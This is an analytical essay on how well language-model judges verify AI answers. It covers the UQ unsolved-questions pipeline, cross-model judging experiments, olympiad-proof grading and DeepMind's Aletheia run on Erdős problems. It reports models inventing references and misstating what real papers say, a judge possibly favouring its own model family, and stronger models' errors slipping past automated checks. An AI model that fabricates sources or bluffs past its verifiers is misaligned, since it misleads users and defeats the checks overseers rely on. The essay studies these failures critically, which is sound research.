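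In a second check, human reviewers judged four models' answers to 25 of the unsolved questions. The validator and the reviewers both rejected every answer from o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, but a validator that rejected everything would have matched the reviewers too. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro's results were informative. The validator passed three of its answers and the reviewers accepted one. They agreed on 92% of the answers, while rejecting everything would have given 96% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement.

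The reviewers also read the validator's reasoning and found it sound for only 76% of Gemini's answers, compared with 96% to 100% for the other three models. Gemini was also the only model that had produced a correct answer, but with 25 answers per model, the overlap may be a coincidence.

A more basic difference is that exam questions have short final answers, while many UQ questions call for a proof or a sourced explanation. The exam's answer key shows only whether the final answer is right, but the correctness prompt also asks the judge to check the reasoning. If the judge follows the prompt and rejects a right answer reached by a bad argument, the test counts the rejection as a mistake. The true-accept rates may therefore understate how well the validator works.

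The exam's answer key also contains errors. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions with help from experts and models. They confirmed 668 as they stood, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. A revision could mean rewording the question or correcting the worked solution, so these figures don't show how many answers in the key were wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that, of 99 physics questions examined closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible.

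When the answer key is wrong, a correct answer counts as wrong, and accepting it counts as a false accept. Some of the 49 false accepts may be of this kind, in which case the pipeline's real precision was above 31%. The base rate could also be considerably higher. Eight recent models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the corrected exam, and even 7 points would add 35 correct answers to the original 65. But the gain might be smaller for mid-2025 models, and some of it comes from repaired questions, so these figures can't be used to correct the table.

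All of the judges in the table date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and newer models score much higher on the exam. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*), and its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists a score of 74.2% with tools. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.7% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 57.2%. The conditions and the selection of questions differ, so these scores aren't directly comparable with o3's 20%, but the improvement is plainly large.

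With a base rate of 74%, the old o3 pipeline's error rates would give a precision of about 90%, even if the judge didn't improve. The error rates would probably change, though, since the mistakes a much stronger model still makes may be harder to spot. An exam on which most answers are correct is also a worse stand-in for unsolved questions.

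## Pass rates and points of failure on 500 unsolved questions

Nie and colleagues ran the validator on eight models' answers to the 500 UQ questions. The project later added two more models. Answers from the strongest models passed more than ten times as often as answers from some weaker ones, but most of the passing answers that people checked were wrong.

### From 3 million questions to 500

The team began with about 3 million unanswered questions from 80 Stack Exchange sites and narrowed them down in three steps.

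| Step | Questions left | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting unanswered questions | about 3,000,000 | |
| Applying fixed rules | 33,916 | 1.1% |
| Screening with models | 7,685 | 22.7% |
| Human selection | 500 | 6.5% |

The rules kept questions that were at least two years old, had no answers and ranked in the top 10% of their site's unanswered questions by votes. They also set minimum numbers of views and votes, which varied by site. The rules excluded questions with images. They also excluded questions with "why" in the title, because these often have no single right answer.

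In the model screening, GPT-4o tried to answer each question, and o4-mini then rated both the question and the attempt. A question passed only if o4-mini found it clear, answerable and objective in all three ratings. O4-mini's average estimates also had to be no more than 40% for the chance that GPT-4o's answer was right and no more than 70% for the chance that experts could solve the question.

This biases the comparison between models. GPT-4o is also tested below as an answer model, on questions that were included partly because o4-mini had rated GPT-4o's answers to them as wrong. That selection explains part of GPT-4o's low score, and it may also put models that make the same mistakes at a disadvantage.

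For the human selection, the team mostly took the questions with the most votes from the large sites, including the top 200 from MathOverflow, a site for research mathematicians. Reviewers picked questions from the smaller sites by hand.

About 70% of the final set comes from the sites MathOverflow, Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science, so the overall pass rates mostly describe performance on mathematics. Another 35 questions come from Science Fiction & Fantasy. The rest cover a mix of topics. UQ's *All Questions* page includes a question about a specification language that IBM used internally in the 1980s, and another about whether animals adapt their calls to a deaf member of the group.

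"Unsolved" here means that nobody had posted an answer on Stack Exchange. Some are hard research problems, while others may just not have reached someone who knew the answer. Nie and colleagues solved one by finding a 1971 comic about astronauts on one of Jupiter's moons.

### How many answers passed

The table shows how many of each model's answers passed the three-stage o3 pipeline and what people found when they checked some of them. The human checks date from 22 September 2025. The figures for GPT-5 and K2-Think, a model from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, come from UQ's *About Unsolved Questions* page as it stood in June 2026.

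| Answer model | Answers that passed | Pass rate | Passing answers checked | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 of 500 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| K2-Think | 0 of 498 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6 of 500 | 1.2% | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7 of 500 | 1.4% | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11 of 500 | 2.2% | 5 | 1 |
| o4-mini | 25 of 500 | 5.0% | 14 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 of 500 | 5.0% | 10 | 3 |
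| o3 | 44 of 500 | 8.8% | 25 | 1 |
| o3-pro | 75 of 500 | 15.0% | 46 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 88 of 500 | 17.6% | not stated | 0 |

Chance could explain some of these gaps, including Claude Opus 4's one-question lead over the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the difference between GPT-5 and o3-pro. The gap between o3 and o3-pro, a version of o3 that spends longer on each answer, is too big for chance to explain.

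The pass rates also show that the exam results don't carry over to the unsolved questions. On the exam, this pipeline accepted about 11% of wrong answers. If it did the same here, a model that got all 500 questions wrong would still have about 55 answers accepted. Only o3-pro and GPT-5 had more. The pipeline must have been stricter with the other eight models than it was on the exam, and much stricter with some. One likely reason is that its last prompt rejects any answer that is partial or short on detail, and an answer to a research question is more likely to have those faults than a one-line exam answer.

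Nie and colleagues also report results for a "diamond" subset of 25 especially popular questions. o3-pro passed three of these (12%) and o3 passed one (4%), though the paper gives the percentages as 4.0% and 2.0%. People checked three of the four answers, and all three were wrong.

### Where the answers failed

The paper's eighth finding is that weaker models fail earlier in the pipeline. The evidence is a chart with one bar per answer model, divided into answers that failed at each stage and answers that passed all three.

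Very few answers from o3-pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed the first stage, which checks whether the answer fits the question. More answers from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed it. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 often failed the second stage, which checks facts and logic. Nie and colleagues suggest that these two models write fluent but factually unreliable answers. Stronger models also had more answers that passed all three stages.

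The chart is easy to misread because an answer that fails the first stage never reaches the second. A model can have few failures at the second stage because its facts are good, or because most of its answers had already gone. To tell these apart, we need the conditional pass rate, which is the share of the answers reaching a stage that pass it. Here is an invented example with two models:

| Invented example | Model A | Model B |
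|---|---|---|
| Answers at the start | 500 | 500 |
| Failed stage 1 | 300 | 100 |
| Failed stage 2 | 100 | 200 |
| Failed stage 3 | 90 | 180 |
| Passed everything | 10 | 20 |
| Conditional pass rate, stage 1 | 40% | 80% |
| Conditional pass rate, stage 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Conditional pass rate, stage 3 | 10% | 10% |

Model B's whole advantage comes from stage 1, where it passes twice as many answers as the other model. The two models do equally well at stage 2, so Model B also has twice as many failures there. A bar chart of those failures would make it look as if Model B had a problem with facts.

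Even conditional pass rates don't give a fair comparison between models. Model A's answers at stage 2 are the 40% that passed a strict first stage. If those were also its most accurate answers, its stage 2 pass rate would make it look better than it is.

The same caution applies to Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1. They may be unusually bad at facts, or they may be good enough to pass the first stage and fail at the next, which weaker models' answers never reach. The dataset that UQ released doesn't show which explanation is right, because it includes the questions with their votes and comments but no model answers or verdicts.

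Based on the chart's description, nearly all of o3-pro's and Gemini's answers passed the first stage. Roughly 15% of o3-pro's answers then passed the remaining checks, compared with roughly 5% of Gemini's, so the threefold gap between the two models arose almost entirely in the fact and correctness checks.

### Are the stages "calibrated"?

The chart shows failures spread over all three stages, so Nie and colleagues also conclude that the stages are "calibrated", meaning that each one adds useful filtering and the last isn't too strict.

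I don't think this follows. Suppose the three stages rejected answers at random, stopping 32%, 47% and 89% of the answers that reached them. Out of 500 answers, each stage would stop about 160, and 20 would pass. The failures would be spread almost evenly across the stages, but the 20 answers that passed would be no better on average than the original 500.

A stage is useful only if it rejects wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones, and if the other stages would miss those wrong answers. In a rough test of this on the exam data, o3 accepted 117 answers using only the correctness check with reflection, of which 33 were correct. With the full pipeline, it accepted 71, of which 22 were correct. Adding the first two stages therefore removed 42% of the wrong answers and 33% of the correct ones. The ratio of right to wrong answers improved by only about 14%, and with so few correct answers,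 the true improvement could be zero.

The first two stages might be more useful on the UQ questions, where answers are longer and can more easily drift off topic. But the chart can't confirm this, because it doesn't show which of the rejected answers were correct.

### What human reviewers found

Together, the eight models in the paper produced 193 passing answers to 144 questions. The team asked experts and the people who posted the questions to judge the answers. By September 2025 they had verdicts for 91 questions, and 10 of those had a correct answer. Six of the ten were in mathematics, and the others were in physics, statistics, programming and the history of computing.

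That is 11%, well below the pipeline's precision of 31% on the exam. But the 91 checked questions aren't a random sample. As Nie and colleagues point out, it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than to confirm that it is right, so wrong answers got their verdicts sooner. The share of questions with a correct answer would be 7% if none of the 53 unchecked questions had one, and 44% if all of them did.

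The figures for individual models are even less certain. Gemini's 3 out of 10 is a much higher rate than o3-pro's 4 out of 46, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from about 11% to 60% for Gemini and from about 3% to 20% for o3-pro. The intervals also don't account for the bias in which answers people checked.

#### Why reviewers rejected answers

Invented references were a common problem. In one answer about mathematical logic, o3-pro cited a 1994 paper with two authors, a journal, a volume and page numbers. The journal and volume are real, but the paper doesn't exist. The reviewer discovered this by checking the journal's table of contents and marked the answer incorrect for that reason, without judging the mathematics. A program that looked up references could have caught the error before human review.

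Other passing answers amounted to saying that nobody knows. o3 gave the answer "Nobody knows" to a question about whether a certain search method is always fast on a class of logic problems. Another answer, listed on UQ's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* page, described its question as "a famous open problem". Both failed human review, but the last validation stage should already have rejected them, because its prompt instructs the judge to reject answers that only report that a problem is open.

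Sometimes the judge accepted wrong answers to the same question from different companies' models. UQ's *DeepSeek R1* and *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* pages both list a number theory question about whether a certain expression can be rational. Both models' answers passed the pipeline but failed human review.

#### How reliable the human verdicts are

Some of the answers that reviewers marked wrong were still useful. One person wanted to identify a story they had read years ago about a man who wakes up to find that society has collapsed. o3-pro identified it as Wilson Tucker's *The Year of the Quiet Sun*. The asker thought this was probably right, but reviewers marked the answer incorrect because it also included made-up details about the book's length and publication history. Someone later posted the same title on Stack Exchange, citing the model's answer, and the asker accepted it.

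Reviewers weren't consistent about open problems either. One question asked whether a certain way of extending the rational numbers can keep producing new numbers forever. o3-pro answered that this is not known, and the asker approved, so Nie and colleagues counted the answer as correct, though borderline.

At least one answer that the UQ team counted as correct is wrong. The question concerns a matrix of random numbers from a normal distribution, with each row multiplied by its own fixed factor. QR decomposition then turns the columns into perpendicular vectors of length 1, and the asker wanted to know the probability distribution of the result. DeepSeek-R1 gave a formula for a known distribution. The asker said it looked right at first glance, and a mathematics PhD student on the UQ team agreed.

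The formula is right only for a matrix with one column. For example, with two rows and two columns, the formula makes every direction equally likely for the first column of the result. But the procedure changes the first column of the matrix only by rescaling it to length 1, so if one row has a much larger factor than the other, the column will usually point close to that row's axis. DeepSeek-R1 named the distribution that a different procedure produces, one that treats all the columns alike.

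This was DeepSeek-R1's only verified answer, so its verified count should probably be zero. These answers can be hard to check, since o3, the asker on first reading and a mathematician all missed the error.

#### What GPT-5's zero means

GPT-5 has the highest pass rate in the table but no verified answers. UQ's *GPT-5* page states that the model hasn't solved any questions yet, but it doesn't state how many of the model's 88 passing answers anyone has checked.

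People have probably checked very few of GPT-5's 88 passing answers. The verified counts for the other models were the same in June 2026 as in September 2025, which suggests that checking had largely stopped. If GPT-5's passing answers are correct as often as the o3-pro answers that people checked, about 9% of the time, then about eight of the 88 would be correct. The chance of checking all 88 and finding none correct would be about 1 in 3,000. If people had checked only 20, the chance would be 16%.

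Neither GPT-5's 17.6% pass rate nor its zero verified answers is much evidence of whether its answers are better or worse than o3-pro's. UQ ranks models by verified answers, which puts GPT-5 sixth, behind DeepSeek-R1. K2-Think also has zero verified answers, but in its case none passed the pipeline, so there were none to check.

### Why stronger models' answers pass more often

There are at least four possible explanations for the pattern in the pass rates:

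- Stronger models give more correct answers.
- Their answers are more relevant to the question.
- Their errors are harder to detect.
- The judge, o3, favours answers from OpenAI's models, which include most of the strongest ones here.

More than one of these could be true. To see how much correct answers could explain, we can set a minimum and a maximum for the number of wrong answers from each model that passed. The minimum is the number that reviewers judged wrong, and the maximum also counts every unchecked answer as wrong.

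| Answer model | Passed | Wrong answers that passed: minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11 | 4 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 | 7 | 22 |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 | 23 |
| o3 | 44 | 24 | 43 |
| o3-pro | 75 | 42 | 71 |

At least 42 wrong answers from o3-pro passed validation, compared with at most 7 from Claude Opus 4. These bounds hold whether the unchecked answers are right or wrong, so they aren't affected by bias in which answers people checked. Even if reviewers wrongly rejected half of those 42, o3-pro would still have at least three times as many as Claude Opus 4. Nearly all of the models' answers to these questions were probably wrong, so dividing by 500 gives a rough false-accept rate of 8% to 14% for o3-pro and at most about 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.

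At most 33 of o3-pro's passing answers were correct, but it had 68 more passing answers than Claude Opus 4, so correct answers can explain only part of its lead. If the unchecked answers were right as often as the checked ones, only six or seven of its passing answers would be correct. By contrast, up to 18 of Gemini's 25 passing answers could be correct, enough to explain its whole lead over Claude Opus 4 and nearly all of its lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

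Relevance matters for the weakest models, which lost more answers at the first stage, but it can't be the main reason for the largest gaps in pass rate. Only six of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 500 answers passed overall. If its answers had passed the later stages at o3-pro's rate of about 15%, about 460 would have had to fail the first stage, which doesn't fit Nie and colleagues' description of failures spread over all three stages. Relevance also can't explain why o3-pro did better than Gemini, since both passed the first stage nearly every time.

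Two possible explanations remain for why so many of o3-pro's wrong answers passed. Its errors may be harder to detect, or the judge may favour its own model family. These results can't separate the two. A judge without web access would struggle to catch an error like the made-up paper in a real journal. But nobody rated how hard the errors were to spot, and the judge also missed some obvious ones, such as the answers that only said the problem was open.

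There are some signs that o3, as a judge, favours OpenAI's models. Gemini answered more exam questions correctly than o3 did, yet o3 had 44 answers to the unsolved questions accepted and Gemini had 25. Of the answers that people checked, 3 of Gemini's 10 were correct, compared with 1 of o3's 25. Across all the models in the paper, 7 of 85 checked answers from OpenAI's models were correct (8%), compared with 4 of 21 from other companies' models (19%). We would expect lower precision for OpenAI's models if o3 accepted their answers more readily. But a gap of this size could easily be chance, and it shrinks if DeepSeek-R1's faulty answer is counted as incorrect, which lowers the other companies' figure to 3 of 21.

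The same pipeline showed no clear favouritism on the exam, but that test didn't include o3-pro, the model most closely related to the judge and so the most likely to make the same errors. GPT-4o is also an OpenAI model, but its zero is weak evidence against favouritism because the team selected the questions partly for GPT-4o's failure to answer them.

Nie and colleagues used only o3 as the judge for these pass rates. Running the same answers through a pipeline with a judge from another company, such as Gemini, would directly test for favouritism towards OpenAI's models. If o3-pro's wrong answers still passed far more often than Claude's, favouritism couldn't be the main explanation.

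## Fifteen models judging one another: why strong models' errors pass more often

The UQ results don't show whether o3-pro's wrong answers passed so often because they were hard to detect or because o3 favours related models. To separate the two explanations, researchers need judges from several companies to mark the same models' responses to questions with known answers. Zhou and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2025.

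The study used 15 models: GPT-4o and 14 open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. The open models had 2 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Every model answered the questions and judged the answers of all 15, including its own. The 12 public test sets supplied 2,347 mathematics problems (from school exercises to olympiad level), 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 questions on reasoning in ordinary language.

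Each model answered every question 64 times. The verifiers then judged eight of the 64 answers without seeing the answer key. Four of the eight were right and four were wrong where the model had produced enough of each.

Strong models fail mostly on hard questions, while weak models also fail on easy ones. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared wrong answers only on questions that every model had got wrong at least once, using one wrong answer per model for each question. They did the same for correct answers.

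Qwen2.5-72B, the largest open model in the set, accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B. Acceptance of correct answers varied much less. It was mostly above 70% and approached 100% for the strongest answer models.

Even if the verifier accepted every correct answer from Qwen3-32B, it would be only 1.2 times as likely to accept a correct answer as a wrong one, so its approval would be almost no evidence that an answer is correct.

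Favouritism can't be the main cause here, even though the verifier and the stronger answer model in this example are both Qwen models, because the rejection rate also fell for nearly all the other verifiers in all three subject areas. The trend also held with a larger model, Qwen3-235B, with two verifiers that reason at length before giving a verdict, and with two differently worded prompts. Hard-to-detect errors are therefore the better guess for o3-pro too, although o3-pro is closer to its judge than most of these models were to theirs.

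Errors in the answer key can't explain much of a gap this big. They could produce a similar pattern, since some of a strong model's "wrong" answers may be right, and questions with a faulty key are likely to stay in the comparison because even models that answer them correctly get marked wrong. But for Qwen3-32B's real errors to be as detectable as Llama's, about three-quarters of its answers marked wrong would have to be correct.

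The 83% may not be typical, because Qwen2.5-72B is a lenient judge. Gupta and Joshi cite tests that used single symbols and stock opening phrases in place of real answers. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% of these on average, and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%.

### Why the errors are harder to see

Zhou and colleagues illustrate their explanation with a probability problem. Two people each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the task is to find the probability that their sum is even. The only even prime is 2, so the sum is even if both people pick 2 (1 chance in 36) or both pick an odd prime (25 chances in 36). The answer is 26/36, or 13/18.

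Llama-3.1-8B correctly listed the cases, including the one where the sum is odd, but then added them all together and concluded that an odd sum is impossible. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction, rejected the answer and calculated 13/18 itself.

GPT-4o made one mistake, near the start, when it stated that both numbers must be odd, although 2 + 2 is also even. The rest of its reasoning followed consistently from that claim and gave an answer of 25/36. The same verifier repeated the false claim and accepted the answer. It had solved the problem when judging Llama's answer, but GPT-4o's consistent argument led it to miss the error.

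To see whether this holds more widely, the team had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong answers for surface errors: self-contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or facts, and missing final answers. The stronger the answer model, the smaller the share of its wrong answers that had such an error.

This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the comparison is between models, and strong models differ from weak ones in other ways, such as how confidently they write. A more direct test would be to check whether verifiers reject a single model's wrong answers more often when those answers contain surface errors. The detector is also a language model, so it may miss some of the same errors as the verifiers, which would make the strong models' answers look cleaner than they are.

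### Splitting the pass rate

We can use these results to work out how much of a higher pass rate comes from correct answers and how much from undetected errors. The table uses the two false-accept rates above, 32% for a weak answer model and 83% for a strong one. For the other inputs, we assume that the verifier accepts 90% of the weak model's correct answers and 95% of the strong model's, and we assume round numbers for the accuracies.

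| Of 1,000 candidate answers | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Pass rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, 40% correct | 360 | 192 | 55% | 65% |
| Strong model, 40% correct | 380 | 498 | 88% | 43% |
| Strong model, 70% correct | 665 | 249 | 91% | 73% |
| Weak model, 1% correct | 9 | 317 | 33% | 3% |
| Strong model, 5% correct | 48 | 789 | 84% | 6% |

In the first two rows, the models are equally accurate, but the strong model's pass rate is 33 percentage points higher. Correct answers account for 2 of those points and undetected errors for the other 31. A reviewer would be worse off with the answers that passed from the strong model, because most of them are wrong.

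Equal accuracy is unrealistic, though. If the strong model is right 70% of the time, its lead in pass rate is 36.2 points, of which 30.5 come from correct answers and 5.7 from wrong ones. The 5.7 combines two opposing effects. The strong model gives half as many wrong answers, which would reduce its lead by 9.6 points if they were as easy to detect as the weak model's. But they are much harder to detect, which adds 15.3 points.

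Precision still rises from 65% with the weak model to 73% with the strong one, because the strong model supplies many more correct answers. But the check itself helps the strong model much less, raising the share of correct answers from 70% to 73%, compared with 40% to 65% for the weak model.

The ratio *t*/*f* falls from 2.8 for the weak model to 1.14 for the strong one, a factor of about 2.5. The strong model's answers that pass are therefore more reliable only if its ratio of right to wrong answers is at least 2.5 times the weak model's. If the weak model is right 40% of the time, the strong model needs an accuracy of at least 62%.

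The last two rows cover very hard questions, where nearly all answers from both models are wrong. The strong model's pass rate is 51 points higher, but correct answers account for only about 4 of those points. Precision doubles, but 94% of the answers that pass are still wrong. The UQ pass rates show a similar pattern, although that pipeline rejects far more answers than this single check does.

### Filtering helps weaker models more

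If verifiers catch more of a weak model's errors than a strong model's, filtering should narrow the accuracy gap between them. Zhou and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o as the verifier. For each question, they took 64 attempts and calculated the share of correct answers among those GPT-4o accepted. If it rejected all 64, they used the answering model's unfiltered accuracy.

The most striking result came from the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma2. The smaller model was 10.3 percentage points behind before filtering and 2.5 points behind afterward, so filtering closed 75.7% of the gap. This result comes from 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, which the 15 models solved 70% to 80% of the time on average. On the full sets of questions, filtering mostly closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger model.

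On the same 181 problems, GPT-4o used an average of 193 tokens (chunks of text) to judge an answer, compared with 482 to write one. After GPT-4o filtered answers from the small model Qwen3-4B, 95.4% of those that passed were correct, about the same as GPT-4o's own unfiltered answers (95.2%). But Qwen3-4B was already right 93.8% of the time without a filter, so there was little room for improvement.

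On harder problems, the bigger model kept its advantage. The team chose among three sizes of Gemma2 by measuring how accurately a verifier, Qwen3-32B, judged each one's answers on half of the problems. This method selected the 2-billion-parameter model for easy problems, the 9-billion for medium ones and the 27-billion for hard ones. On the other half, these choices proved sensible for the amount of computing they required. A filter can only select from the answers a model writes, so it can't help a weak model that never finds the answer to a hard question.

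### When the verifier's own solution is wrong

The strength of the answer model mainly affected how many wrong answers got through. The difficulty of the problem mainly affected how many correct ones did. Verifiers accepted correct answers less often as problems got harder, but their rejection of wrong answers showed no clear trend. (The two verifiers that reasoned at length were an exception, since they also caught more errors on easier problems.)

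The likely reason is that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare results. In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. What is the chance that the bags end up with the same contents? After Alice's move, Bob has six balls, two of them the same colour. He has to return one of those two, so the chance is 2/6, or 1/3.

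A small Qwen model got this right. GPT-4o, as the verifier, agreed that two of the six possible outcomes were favourable, but then calculated 1/5 and rejected the answer because it didn't match its own result.

Zhou and colleagues looked for such mistakes in a large sample of GPT-4o's verdicts. On hard problems, GPT-4o's own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of the cases where it rejected a correct answer. This figure is approximate because GPT-4.1-mini counted the mistakes, and more than half of the false rejections remain unexplained.

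On some multiple-choice questions, comparing answers this way is worse than flipping a coin. Suppose there are three options and the verifier picks a wrong one. It will reject every correct answer and accept the wrong answers that match its own, which are about half of them. Its balanced accuracy is then (0 + 50%) / 2 = 25%, when guessing would give 50%. The verifiers did fall below 50% on the hardest reasoning questions, some of which have three options.

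This is a concern for the last stage of the UQ validator, whose prompt requires the judge to work out at least a partial solution. The judge's solution to an unsolved question will often be wrong, and the judge may then reject a correct answer that differs from it.

### How much a stronger verifier helps

Across the full set of problems, models that were better at solving them were also better at judging answers. The correlation was strongest at medium difficulty, where it was above 0.9.

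On hard problems, a better solver was often no better as a judge. For example, on mathematics problems that models solved 20% to 30% of the time on average, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both had a balanced accuracy of about 70% as judges. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B could both solve nearly all of the easiest problems, yet their accuracy as judges differed by about 10 points. As with the primes, a verifier that can solve a problem may still miss someone else's mistake.

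Using GPT-4o as the verifier instead of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B also made little difference on the hardest and easiest problems, or when the answer model was strong. In those cases, filtering with either verifier improved precision by about 10 points at most.

A pipeline for unsolved questions combines hard problems with strong answer models, so these results suggest a better judge won't help much. But "hard" here means hard for the models of 2024 and early 2025. Zhou and colleagues think a verifier must reach a certain level of solving ability before it can judge reliably, and none of theirs may have reached it on the hardest problems.

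### Stronger models and olympiad proofs

Evidence from more capable models supports that view. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 80 problems from recent mathematics olympiads and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions. People with mathematical training then spent more than 500 hours grading 1,860 steps in 200 of the solutions.

The 29 models the team used as verifiers differed widely in accuracy. When judging whether a whole solution was correct, GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 had 78%, and Qwen2.5-72B, the verifier from Zhou and colleagues' main example, had 61%. The weakest verifiers accepted almost every step. So a stronger verifier did help on these hard problems, at least when it was much stronger than those in the earlier experiment.

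Longer reasoning also helped. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B scored 61 at its lowest reasoning setting and 75 at its highest, on a 100-point measure that combines accuracy on correct and incorrect steps. A majority vote over many quick judgments from the smaller gpt-oss-20B hardly improved its results.

Some of the missed errors were gaps in the argument rather than false statements. In one solution, Gemini showed that two expressions were equal for a single value and then treated them as equal for all values. Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly good open verifier from ByteDance, accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

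The three answer models also served as verifiers, and all three caught Claude's errors most easily. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues, since Claude was the weakest solver of the three, with only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72. But Gemini's errors were the hardest to catch, even though GPT-5 wrote more fully correct solutions. A model's strength seems to matter, but the way it writes or goes wrong must matter as well.

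Gemini's errors were the hardest for GPT-5 to catch too, so favouritism isn't the whole explanation. Gemini may still favour its own correct steps, since it accepted 93% of them and only 85% of GPT-5's.

The grading rules could exaggerate these differences. A step counts as wrong if it depends on an earlier mistake, even if the step itself is sound. If a verifier misses an early mistake in a coherent solution, it will probably accept every step that depends on that mistake, and each one adds to the verifier's error count. Because there were only three answer models, the results should be treated as partial support.

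*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) compares three small open models with four larger ones, including Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3, on five test sets. It measures how well three other language models, the raters, can tell whether an answer is right when they see the reasoning given for it. The raters tended to do worse on answers from the most accurate models, and often did best on answers from the small OLMo2-7B. The difference came mainly from wrong answers. On school mathematics problems, for instance, the raters did about equally well on correct answers from all seven models.

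This is close to a replication of the central result, using some different answer models. It doesn't cover models released later in 2026, whose remaining mistakes may be different again.

However, newer models don't always err towards accepting. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra, on writing programs that check the work of AI agents. Every model's programs were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. Depending on the model, they accepted 21% to 70% of the valid solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of the invalid ones. The test doesn't compare weak and strong answer models, and it covers only these programs, not the verdicts the models would give after reading an answer.

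### Judging research proposals

All the questions so far have answers that people can mark right or wrong. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on a less clear-cut task, judging which of two proposals for AI safety research is better.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote each proposal in response to a prompt describing a research problem. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. At first they agreed only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. The final test therefore includes only the 92 pairs where a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores matched that researcher's preference about 77% of the time, which is the estimate of human performance.

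The models did much worse. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, and the worst did so about 41% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near the 50% expected from guessing, even though both were among the strongest models at general tasks. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, but none of the other models that Baig and colleagues tested with longer reasoning improved consistently.

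Some of the failures had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, despite instructions not to. When the team removed the prompt, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs whose proposals shared a prompt.

Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs and 60% overall, which implies that it got only about four of the 18 same-prompt pairs right. A pipeline that screens several answers to the same question would face comparisons like those 18, so the 69% may overstate how accurate Fable 5 would be there.

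The test is a limited measure of verifiers. They choose between two proposals instead of judging one on its own, and the test measures their agreement with people who often disagree among themselves. Because a single model wrote all the proposals, the test also can't show whether a stronger model's proposals would be harder to judge.

With only 92 pairs, each model's score is also uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the models' ranking means little. Fable 5 scored only slightly above the range that guessing could explain, and the other models all scored within it.

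## Screening AI answers to 700 Erdős problems

The UQ team got human verdicts on only some of the answers that passed its validator. In December 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, an AI agent for mathematics, on 700 problems that a public database listed as open. Mathematicians then graded every answer that the agent's verifier had approved. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*.

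The problems come from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of questions before his death in 1996. The mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them in 2023, and by January 2026 his database held 1,179 problems, 41% of which had known solutions. "Open" in the database means roughly that at least one professional mathematician looked online for a published solution and didn't find one.

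### How Aletheia writes and checks an answer

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe the agent, Aletheia, in a companion paper, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*. Aletheia has three parts, all of which run on the same version of Google's Gemini Deep Think. A generator writes a solution in ordinary mathematical prose, a verifier looks for errors, and a reviser tries to fix them. The loop ends when the verifier approves an answer or the attempts reach a preset limit. If they reach the limit without an approved answer, Aletheia reports that it has failed.

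The verifier judges the finished solution separately from the long reasoning that produced it. The team found that the model detected flaws this way that it had missed while writing. They suggest it missed them either because training may reward bluffing or because a long chain of reasoning may make a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is.

After the team trained Aletheia to search the web, it mostly stopped inventing papers, but it still misreported what real papers contain. In one output, it credits a 1976 paper by Galambos with a "classical result" about prime factors that isn't in the paper. A program that only checked whether cited papers exist would pass this citation.

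The automated screen ends with the verifier's approval. Everything after that was human work.

### From 700 problems to 13 answers

| Step | Decided by | Left | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | | 700 | |
| Approved by the verifier | Aletheia | 212 | 30% |
| Clear enough to grade | People | 200 | 94% |
| Technically correct | People | 63 | 31.5% |
| Answers the intended question | People | 13 | 21% |
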